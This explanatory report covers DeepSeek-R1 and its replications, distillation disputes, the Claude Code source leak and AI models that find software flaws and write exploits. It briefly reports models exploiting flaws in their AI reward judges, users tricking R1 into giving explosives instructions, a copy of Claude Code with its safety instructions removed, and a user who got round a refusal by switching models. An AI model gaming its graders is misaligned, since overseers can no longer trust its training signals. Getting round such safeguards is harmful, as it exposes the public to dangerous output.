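DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, its own general language model. V3-Base has 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token, and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to this model. The training problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and all had answers that a program could check. Each problem went through four steps:

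1. The model writes 16 answers.
2. A program compares each result with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. (A further reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, is left out here.)
3. Each answer gets a score A that compares its reward r with those of the other 15: A = (r − m) / s, where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation.
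4. Training makes the text of answers with a positive score more likely and the text of answers with a negative score less likely. A cap limits how much one answer can change the model, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.433, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

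This is why the method needs a good model to start from. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, which was V3-Base's average on the AIME, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will be right. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is only 15%.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each, attempting each problem about 16 times, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown it how to reason, but its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek chose not to have a second AI model judge R1-Zero's reasoning, because a model under this much training tends to find and exploit the judge's flaws.

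R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, since its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek turned the experiment into a product in four further stages:

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, had people and an AI model rewrite them in a readable style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, now with a small extra reward for staying in one language.
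3. It had the resulting model answer many more problems and kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 of them. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It finished with 1,700 more rounds of reinforcement learning. The last 400 also rewarded helpful and harmless answers to general questions. Here DeepSeek did have to use AI judges, and it kept this part short because the model started to exploit them.

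The finished R1 did about as well as OpenAI's December version of o1 on mathematics and competitive programming. It scored lower on tests of science and factual knowledge.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

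The figures for o1 are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from China. Interconnects said R1 was "in the ballpark" but that OpenAI's model was probably better in real use. But R1 was much cheaper, at $2.19 per million output tokens compared with $60 for o1.

DeepSeek puts the cost of training at $294,000, or 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. That excludes salaries, trial runs on a smaller model, and the training of V3-Base. V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times as many as GPT-3, by the formula used earlier for GPT-3 and counting only active weights. The $294,000 is a fair estimate of what it costs to add reasoning to a frontier-class model that a company already owns.

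#### Versions for home computers

Even at 4 bits per weight, R1 needs about 336 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek itself made smaller versions by distilling R1. It fine-tuned six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, on the 800,000 examples from stage 3. It did not train these models further with reinforcement learning.

The version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the AIME, far above o1-preview. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a top gaming card. The smallest version needs less than one gigabyte. Two weeks later, Meyer (2025) reported in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* that a Hugging Face researcher expected such models to lead to capable AI agents on people's own computers and phones.

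Volunteers did most of the work of getting LLaMA to run on home hardware. R1's developer did that work before the release, so the open equivalent and a version for home use came out on the same day.

DeepSeek also found that distillation, which here meant training a small model on R1's answers, worked better than applying reinforcement learning to the small model directly. Reinforcement learning took enormous computing power and might still give a worse result. But DeepSeek expected that going beyond the best existing models would require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

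### Four cheap follow-ups

By 24 January, four days after R1's release, *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had repeated the R1-Zero experiment on a small scale. It used small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and a number game called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Given 7, 25 and 50 and a target of 82, a correct answer is 50 + 25 + 7. The game suits reinforcement learning because a few lines of code can check any answer. A run needed only two graphics chips and cost about $30. The experiment confirmed that DeepSeek's central idea worked on another company's model, but it produced a model that could play Countdown, not a general reasoning model like o1.

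Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, wanted the simplest way to build a general reasoning model. They gathered 59,029 questions, mainly from mathematics competitions, and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, answer them. Unlike OpenAI's service, Google's returned the model's reasoning along with its answers.

They then removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already solve. They picked 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions, across 50 subjects, with a preference for those where Gemini's reasoning had been longest. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

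Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random, for length alone, or for variety alone gave AIME scores about 30% worse on average than training on the paper's selected 1,000. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial improvement over that selection.

The team also found a simple way to make the model, s1, think for longer. Whenever it was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait". The model then often rechecked its work. In one example, it had counted two r's in "raspberry", then went back and found the third. The method raised s1's AIME score from 15 to 17 of the exam's 30 problems (50% to 56.7%). The gains stopped after about six interruptions, and too many could make the model repeat itself.

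DeepScaleR, from February 2025, used reinforcement learning as TinyZero did, but for real mathematics. Luo, Tan and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek's settings directly would take at least 70,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, even for a model with 1.5 billion weights. They reduced this to 3,800 hours by starting from DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which could already reason, and by limiting the length of its answers early in training, then raising the limit. Starting with short answers saved a lot of computing on long, failed attempts.

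Hugging Face's project was the slowest of the four and the most thorough. In *Open-R1* (2025), published on 28 January, Hugging Face announced a plan to rebuild everything DeepSeek had kept back, above all the training data. The project's code page, *Open R1* (2025), lists three steps, which are to copy the distilled models, then R1-Zero, and then the full sequence of training stages. Hugging Face finished the first step on 26 May, when it released 350,000 checked answers from R1 and a model trained on them. In May 2026 the page still marked only that step as complete.

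| Project | Date (2025) | Starting model | Training data | Cost of the final run | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 24 January | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | Countdown puzzles | about $30 | no comparable score |
| s1 | January | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 answers from Gemini | about $50 | 26.7 → 56.7 |
| DeepScaleR | February | R1 distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 40,000 mathematics problems | $4,500 | 28.8 → 43.1 |
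| Open R1, step 1 | 26 May | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 answers from R1 | no total; scripts set up for 8 H100 chips | 52.7 after |

#### How good the copies were

The popular figure of $50 for s1 is, if anything, too high for the final training run. The run used sixteen chips for 26 minutes, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 at the price DeepSeek assumed. Neither figure includes the cost of the 59,000 answers from Gemini, the experiments that showed which 1,000 to keep, or the development of Qwen.

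Muennighoff and colleagues write that s1 beats o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. This is a relative difference, based on scores of 56.7% for s1 and 44.6% for o1-preview on the AIME, which has 30 problems. On the science questions, s1 scored 59.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%. The model copies Gemini's way of doing mathematics, and its AIME score was one problem below Gemini's 60%.

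DeepScaleR's claim to have surpassed o1-preview also needs correcting. Luo and colleagues compared their model's score of 43.1 with 40.0 for o1-preview, but OpenAI had reported 44.6. Their model does beat o1-preview on MATH-500, whichever set of figures is used. Roughly matching o1-preview in mathematics with 1.5 billion weights is still impressive, because a model that small fits on a phone.

Hugging Face's model matched the one it was copying on the AIME, scoring 52.7 against 51.3, but scored 4.5 points lower on MATH-500. Small differences on the AIME mean little, because results for the same model vary. DeepSeek had reported 55.5 for the model being copied, which Hugging Face measured at 51.3 and, on another occasion, at 50.8.

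Step 1 of Open R1 took 126 days from R1's release, almost as long as DeepSeek took to release R1 after o1-preview came out. Other projects were faster because they didn't reproduce most of the original work.

### What the copies took for granted

Muennighoff and colleagues compare s1 with several other models of the same size that learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much of their ability comes from the reasoning examples and how much the models already had.

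| Model (32 billion weights) | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 0 | 26.7 | – |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

The first thousand examples raised the score by 30 points and the next 799,000 raised it by 16, though the teacher models differed and s1 also had the help of the added "Wait". Qwen probably already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the examples taught it to work slowly and check its work, since a thousand worked problems are too few to teach a model that much mathematics. DeepSeek similarly thought its own base model had the potential for complex reasoning before any reinforcement learning.

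The errors in s1's training data are good evidence that the model wasn't learning facts or solutions from it. An AI grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 Gemini answers in that data to be correct. If it had been learning facts or solutions, training on so many wrong answers should have noticeably hurt its performance.

Like the ChatGPT imitations that Gudibande and colleagues tested, the reasoning models learned a style, but this style is useful in itself because a model that checks its work makes fewer mistakes. The examples helped much less on questions that depend more on knowledge. Training on 1,000 examples added only about 11 points on the science test, and training on 800,000 instead added another 2.5.

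Interconnects suspected that R1-Zero's method would fail on older base models, whose training text contained few examples of questions with answers. So although a hobbyist in 2025 could add reasoning to a model for the price of a meal, they depended on Alibaba, Meta or DeepSeek to keep giving away recent models.

None of the student models in the table reached its teacher's score, but a student can outperform its teacher. Hugging Face trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions to programming problems, and it outperformed R1 on a new benchmark of problems from an international olympiad. DeepScaleR used reinforcement learning to improve a distilled model by half. Copying gets a developer close to the original model, but the developer then needs another method to go further.

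### Safeguards after the release

OpenAI argued that reasoning made o1-preview safer because the model could think about the company's rules before answering. The model responded safely to 93% of difficult attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

The same ability is less reassuring in a model that anyone can alter. DeepSeek warns that people can trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was moderately safe, about as safe as GPT-4o, and much safer with a separate risk control system. People who want dangerous instructions and run the weights at home have no reason to add that system.

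### The dispute over distillation

Stanford's Alpaca team had openly trained a model on a closed model's answers, at a tiny scale. After R1, American companies and officials began to say that Chinese competitors were doing the same secretly and at a very large scale.

#### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which its terms forbid. DeepSeek replied in a longer version of its paper, revised for referees at *Nature*, stating that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of V3-Base's training.

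Several facts make it unlikely that R1 is simply a copy of o1. V3-Base's training text ends in July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview. OpenAI hid the chains of thought, so there was little reasoning to copy even after that. R1-Zero's method also worked for other people in TinyZero, which used a different model and no teacher.

The reply leaves some questions open because it is DeepSeek's own account, and its passage on web pages covers only V3-Base. It leaves out the examples used to turn V3-Base into an assistant, some of which DeepSeek reused for R1. DeepSeek also says that V3-Base was trained on a lot of written reasoning, which helped it produce the promising attempts that reinforcement learning needs. If OpenAI's older models wrote some of that reasoning, they contributed to R1, as they have to every model trained on the recent web.

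#### Anthropic's 16 million exchanges

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation a year later, on 23 February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
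| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, programming, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |

The laboratories reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, revealed the campaigns, although no single request looked odd.

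Anthropic's account suggests that distillation had gone beyond copying answers. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to an answer it had already given, which is a way around a hidden chain of thought. They also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. That would fill a gap in the R1 recipe, which works well only where a program can check the result. Other laboratories could use Claude to invent tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning.

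Copying can start very soon after a release. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, account details and in some cases reports from other companies. It linked some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. But outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has an interest here because it competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three companies had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed reported the story. Fortune (2026) also asked where misconduct ends and standard practice begins, since every large developer distils its own models.

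#### How much of the catching-up it explains

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

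Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones. This evidence doesn't rely on claims by an American competitor, so it leaves little doubt that the practice is widespread.

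People disagree much more about how far it explains the narrow gap between Chinese and American models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic falls in between, attributing the progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models.

Counting the exchanges doesn't settle the question. DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than 1% of Anthropic's total and fewer than a fifth of the examples DeepSeek made for R1 with its own models, but they could still matter, since 1,000 examples were enough for s1. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges was as long as the average example in R1's training set, about 5,355 tokens, they would total 70 billion tokens. That is less than half a percent of what V3-Base was trained on, and too little to build a base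 model.

The small replications support the same conclusion. Distillation works quickly and cheaply on a strong base model, and the Chinese companies train such models themselves. It probably shortens their lag, especially for skills like programming with tools, where good training examples are expensive to make. But calling distillation the "main reason" seems too strong for R1, the best-documented case, where DeepSeek published a method that others have since used successfully. The official may be right about the models of 2026, but only the companies could show what their models would have scored without American help.

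Tighter control of accounts would stop only part of the copying. R1's licence lets anyone train on its output. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's in a follow-up to s1. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on open Chinese models, which they can use without false accounts or permission.

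## Claude Code: leaked source and a rewrite within hours

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a product that uses a Claude model to write and edit software on the customer's computer. On 31 March 2026, a security researcher found about 512,000 lines of the code in a public download. The weights of the Claude models did not leak, so using Claude still required access to Anthropic's service.

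Within hours a developer named Sigrid Jin had used a competitor's AI tool to rewrite parts of the program in another programming language. His project, claw-code, had more than 140,000 stars on GitHub by 2 April. But the first version could do very little, and by June its maintainers were directing people with real work to other tools.

### What the leaked program does

A language model only produces text. To fix a bug in somebody's project, it needs another program, called a harness, to show it files and carry out its commands. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eleven such programs, defines an AI agent as a model plus a harness. The basic loop is simple:

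1. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with the tool it wants to use, such as a command that runs the project's tests.
3. The harness checks whether the user's settings allow this, and if so runs the command.
4. It adds the result to the conversation and asks the model what to do next, until the job is finished.

Claude Code has more than 40 tools, each with its own permission checks, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The article also describes how the program handles the limit on how much text a model can read at once. It always shows the model a short index of its notes but opens a note only when the model needs it. The model can search records of old sessions but never reads them in full. A programmer's blog post, AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What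 We Found Inside* (2026), adds that the model must check its notes before relying on them, because they may be out of date.

A few sentences are enough to pass on a design like this, so removing copies of the code could not make it secret again.

### A debugging file in a public package

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry where developers download software. Companies usually compress their code before publishing it, which makes it very hard to read. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code mistakenly included a source map, a debugging file that translates the compressed code back into the original. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage.

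Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The likely error was forgetting to add the one line in a settings file that excludes source maps from the package. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a similar mistake had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by the maker of a rival coding tool, repeats an early theory that blamed a bug in Bun, the software Anthropic used to build the package. AkitaOnRails quotes Bun's creator as replying that the bug affected a part of Bun that Claude Code doesn't use.

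| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Anthropic publishes version 2.1.88 |
| 31 March, 4:23 a.m. in New York | Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announces the discovery on X |
| 31 March, within hours | Users copy the code to GitHub; Anthropic confirms the leak and withdraws the package; Jin publishes his rewrite |
| 31 March, late | GitHub receives Anthropic's takedown notice and goes on to disable about 8,100 repositories |
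| 1 April | Anthropic withdraws the request for all but 97 of them |

Anthropic sent GitHub one takedown notice, not the 8,100 that many reports mention. It used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. Ars Technica reports that the notice named one repository and nearly 100 forks, which are copies under other users' accounts. Anthropic also alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent, so GitHub disabled the whole network, as it had after Meta's 2023 notice about LLaMA. This time the network included many legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. The company said this was an accident, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026).

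### What Jin published before sunrise

Jin wrote on the project's front page, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), that he woke at 4 a.m. to a phone full of messages about the leak, rewrote the core features in Python and published them before sunrise. He doesn't give a time zone, and 4 a.m. in either New York or Seoul would have been before Shou's announcement, so exactly how long the work took is unclear. He used oh-my-codex, a program that coordinates several sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

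The result did much less than Claude Code. Jin wrote that it was "not yet a full runtime-equivalent replacement". The commands he listed for new users print a summary of the project, list its parts and compare it with the leaked original, but none of them starts a coding session. In a few hours, Jin and Codex had mapped the original program and rebuilt some of its structure, but most of the work of making it run remained. Jin was already moving the project to another language, Rust, and the Rust version became the main one.

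#### Stars, forks and actual use

A star on GitHub is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy. People can add either with a click, without ever running the software. These are the recorded figures for claw-code, from ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026) and AkitaOnRails:

| Date (2026) | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | about 39,900 | no figure |
| 2 April | 142,829 | 101,510 |
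| 11 June | 193,624 | over 109,000 |

The project's growth was extraordinary, but Jin's claim that it gained 50,000 stars in two hours, faster than any project before it, is harder to check. AkitaOnRails could not confirm the claim, and Claw Times noticed that the project gave three different totals within a week.

Many of the early visitors may have come for the leaked code itself. According to Jin's front page, the repository at first contained the leaked source, which he then replaced with his rewrite. By 2 April it had 71 forks for every 100 stars, but over the next ten weeks it gained only about 15 forks for every 100 new stars. People who want to save code before it disappears have a good reason to fork it. However, a commenter on Kilo's article wrote that GitHub had also blocked new forks for a time, which could explain some of the drop.

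This could also explain why Kilo reports that the main copy of the leak had 82,000 forks before the takedown, when the network that GitHub disabled had only 8,100 repositories. Kilo's figure fits Jin's repository much better.

There is little evidence of how well claw-code worked. *I Tested the Fastest-Growing GitHub Repo Ever* describes one person, Jim L, trying it on three projects about a week after the leak. It fixed a small bug in 47 seconds, compared with 30 for Claude Code. On a large reorganisation of code, it got stuck, needed three restarts and took roughly eight times as long as Claude Code. Jim L calls the program "v0.3", although the project's files still listed the version as 0.1.3 in June.

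By then ultraworkers' *Claw Code*, the project's later front page, described claw-code as "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch." The maintainers recommended two other tools for real work, which had 889 and 511 stars, together less than 1% of claw-code's total. Developers were still fixing bugs in claw-code, including one that could let someone use a crafted session name to reach files outside the intended folder.

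### Can a rewrite from leaked code be independent?

Copyright protects how a program is written, but not the ideas behind it. Anyone may build a harness that keeps a short index of notes, but they may not copy Anthropic's code for doing so. Kilo quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who thought that rewriting the program in Python probably meant copyright didn't apply. That goes too far, because copyright owners also control translations and adaptations of their work. A version in a new programming language isn't automatically independent of the original, although any copying is harder to see.

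The established way to avoid this problem is a clean room. One team studies the original and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which never sees the original code, builds a new program from the description. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, an American court found that a rewrite made this way did not infringe.

Jin called claw-code a clean-room rewrite, but he had studied the leaked source, and his account of the session begins with him reading the original's structure. AkitaOnRails prefers the term "inspired reimplementation". Jenkins writes in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (2026), a post on the copyright blog IPKat, that claw-code is probably a derivative work, meaning one based on somebody else's. Jin might still have a fair use defence, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, but a court would also consider the effect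 on Anthropic's sales.

Anthropic's copyright in the leaked code is uncertain, because American copyright requires a human author and Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, has said that AI wrote all of his recent contributions. The law is unsettled on how much human direction is enough. If a court decided that Anthropic had provided too little, even the exact copies might be lawful under copyright, and the takedown notice would have had a weak basis.

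#### Why similarity scores don't settle it

Software can measure how similar two programs are, and some developers offer a low score as proof that a rewrite is independent. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, did so in March 2026 after using an AI agent to rewrite it under a more permissive licence. The highest similarity with the previous version was 1.29%. The original author objected, and the dispute was unresolved and had not reached court by June, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

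*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores can show that a rewrite is independent of its source. AI agents rewrote six open-source programs and could read the originals throughout. Of the 54 rewrites that were supposed to have a completely new structure, 42 scored below 25%. Chance had a large influence on the scores. In 7 of the 18 combinations of program and agent, three identical attempts fell on both sides of 25%.

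The researchers then looked for other traces of the original, such as distinctive constants and outside libraries. The rewrites kept many of these, but programs that the researchers had written without the original often had just as many, because the task required them. So a court can't use either test to determine how a program was written. The score matters less for claw-code, since Jin has said that he studied the source.

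Claw-code was still online when Jenkins wrote on 30 April. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an August review of AI-assisted programming, reports that Anthropic's takedowns had reached direct copies but not the AI rewrites, and that no court had ruled on whether an AI rewrite made from the original counts as independent.

### What hobbyists gained

The largest Reddit discussion of the leak was on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models at home. Kilo reports that members wanted to use Claude Code's designs with open-weight models. Jim L did this with claw-code, running it with a local 30-billion-weight Qwen model. Jim L also ran it with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that quality "varied dramatically" between models. A better harness can help a weak model use its abilities, but it doesn't give the model the abilities that Anthropic trained into Claude.

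Hobbyists also had access to open harnesses before the leak. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had published the source code for theirs, and Barbaste and colleagues describe another, Mini-SWE-Agent, that has only about 100 lines. Its reported scores on a standard software-repair test are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times larger, although the developers used different models at different dates. Most of the extra code in the large programs handles safety, error recovery, costs and add-ons. The leak therefore gave hobbyists a detailed example of a successful commercial product rather than their first working coding agent.

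*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (April 2026) already included the leaked code in its survey of about 70 projects. Competitors copied from Claude Code as well. Barbaste and colleagues found that between April and July, OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. OpenAI didn't need the leak for this, because Anthropic documents its hooks for customers.

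Most of the recorded misuse exploited people's curiosity about the code. Trend Micro, a security company, described criminals using the leak as bait for malicious downloads. Kilo mentions attackers who registered npm packages with misleading names to catch developers trying to build the leaked program. AkitaOnRails describes a copy of Claude Code with the usage tracking and the prompts' safety instructions removed. That is a more direct loss of control, but the copy still depended on a model running on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic kept the control that Meta lost when LLaMA's weights leaked.

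### How much faster AI makes copying

AI agents can rewrite small programs fast when they have the source. In 15 of the tests by Moumoula and colleagues, the first rewrite took a median of 18 minutes, and every version passed the researchers' checks after the agents repaired it. But the program had 5,787 lines, and Claude Code has almost 90 times as many. The checks also left much of the original code untested.

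We can't tell from claw-code how quickly someone could have built the program without the leaked source, or how long Jin would have needed without AI. He was also an unusual hobbyist, who had used 25 billion tokens of Claude Code in one year.

Other cases better show what is possible without source code. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes PhotoCraft, an imitation of Adobe Photoshop built with AI agents from public specifications and the program's visible behaviour. After about two weeks it displayed 146 of 170 test files correctly, but its developers rated it only 25 to 35% ready for daily professional use. In another case, a single developer with many agents took about three months to reconstruct the code of a *Call of Duty* game from the finished product. Volunteers had needed nearly two years to do this by hand for a *Zelda*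 game, though the games differ too much for an exact comparison. Both AI projects were fast by older standards but still took far longer than one night.

EleutherAI's volunteers spent about two months writing training code when they tried to copy GPT-3. Agents could probably save much of that time, but the volunteers would still need the computing power to train the model.

AI companies can make their tools refuse some of this work. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 1 November that developers were complaining about a rule that also blocked commissioned projects. Customers can get around such a rule by changing models. Mandel and colleagues describe how Eric Pardee got stuck while using Claude to remove Amazon's software from a tablet he owned, then switched to open-weight Chinese models and finished the job.

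## Finding software flaws: from Claude Mythos to GLM-5.3

In April 2026, soon after the Claude Code leak, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview on some tests of the same ability.

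A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and a patch is the developer's fix for it. An exploit is a program or web page that uses the flaw, for instance to read private files or take over a computer. Writing an exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw, because modern software has several layers of protection and an attacker may have to get through all of them. Open-weight models matched closed ones at finding flaws well before they came close at exploiting them.

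| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | British and American government testers report on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights |
| 25 August | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic warns about GLM-5.3 |
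| 29 October | Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into attacks |

### Why Mythos Preview went only to partners

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. According to the paper, AI was improving so fast that Anthropic expected many other models to gain this ability, which would make serious attacks much easier. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing to give trusted defenders a head start, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

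Some evidence of the model's strength comes from tests on patches. A patch shows roughly where the flaw was, so an attacker can work backwards from it and attack people who haven't updated. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, where it couldn't read the source code. Each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

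The clearest result for defenders comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, so the monthly rate rose about 14-fold. Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes it both to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms. The count doesn't show how many of the bugs attackers would have found.

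Anthropic later divided its strongest model into two products, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5 as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations.

### Three open-weight models in ten weeks

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. The company released GLM-5.2 in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found the model about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai had illegally distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

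The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a broader set of tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but found it far weaker than the best closed models. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of exploit writing, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came next. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested it together before Moonshot released the weights, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The result was fairly reassuring. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Kimi K3 did not exploit any of 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so with 20 of them on average.

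GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. According to Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities in simulated software environments, so the company's description of an "emergent" cyber capability that developed faster than expected is only partly true. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company hadn't planned for the model to more than double its predecessor's score at exploiting vulnerabilities.

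#### The two-week delay

Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners would use the model in controlled settings while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its safeguards. A press article reposted by traeai quotes the company as "taking a staged approach to release" because of the dual-use risks, since the same skills serve attackers and defenders. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-2, but its staged release lasted nearly nine months.

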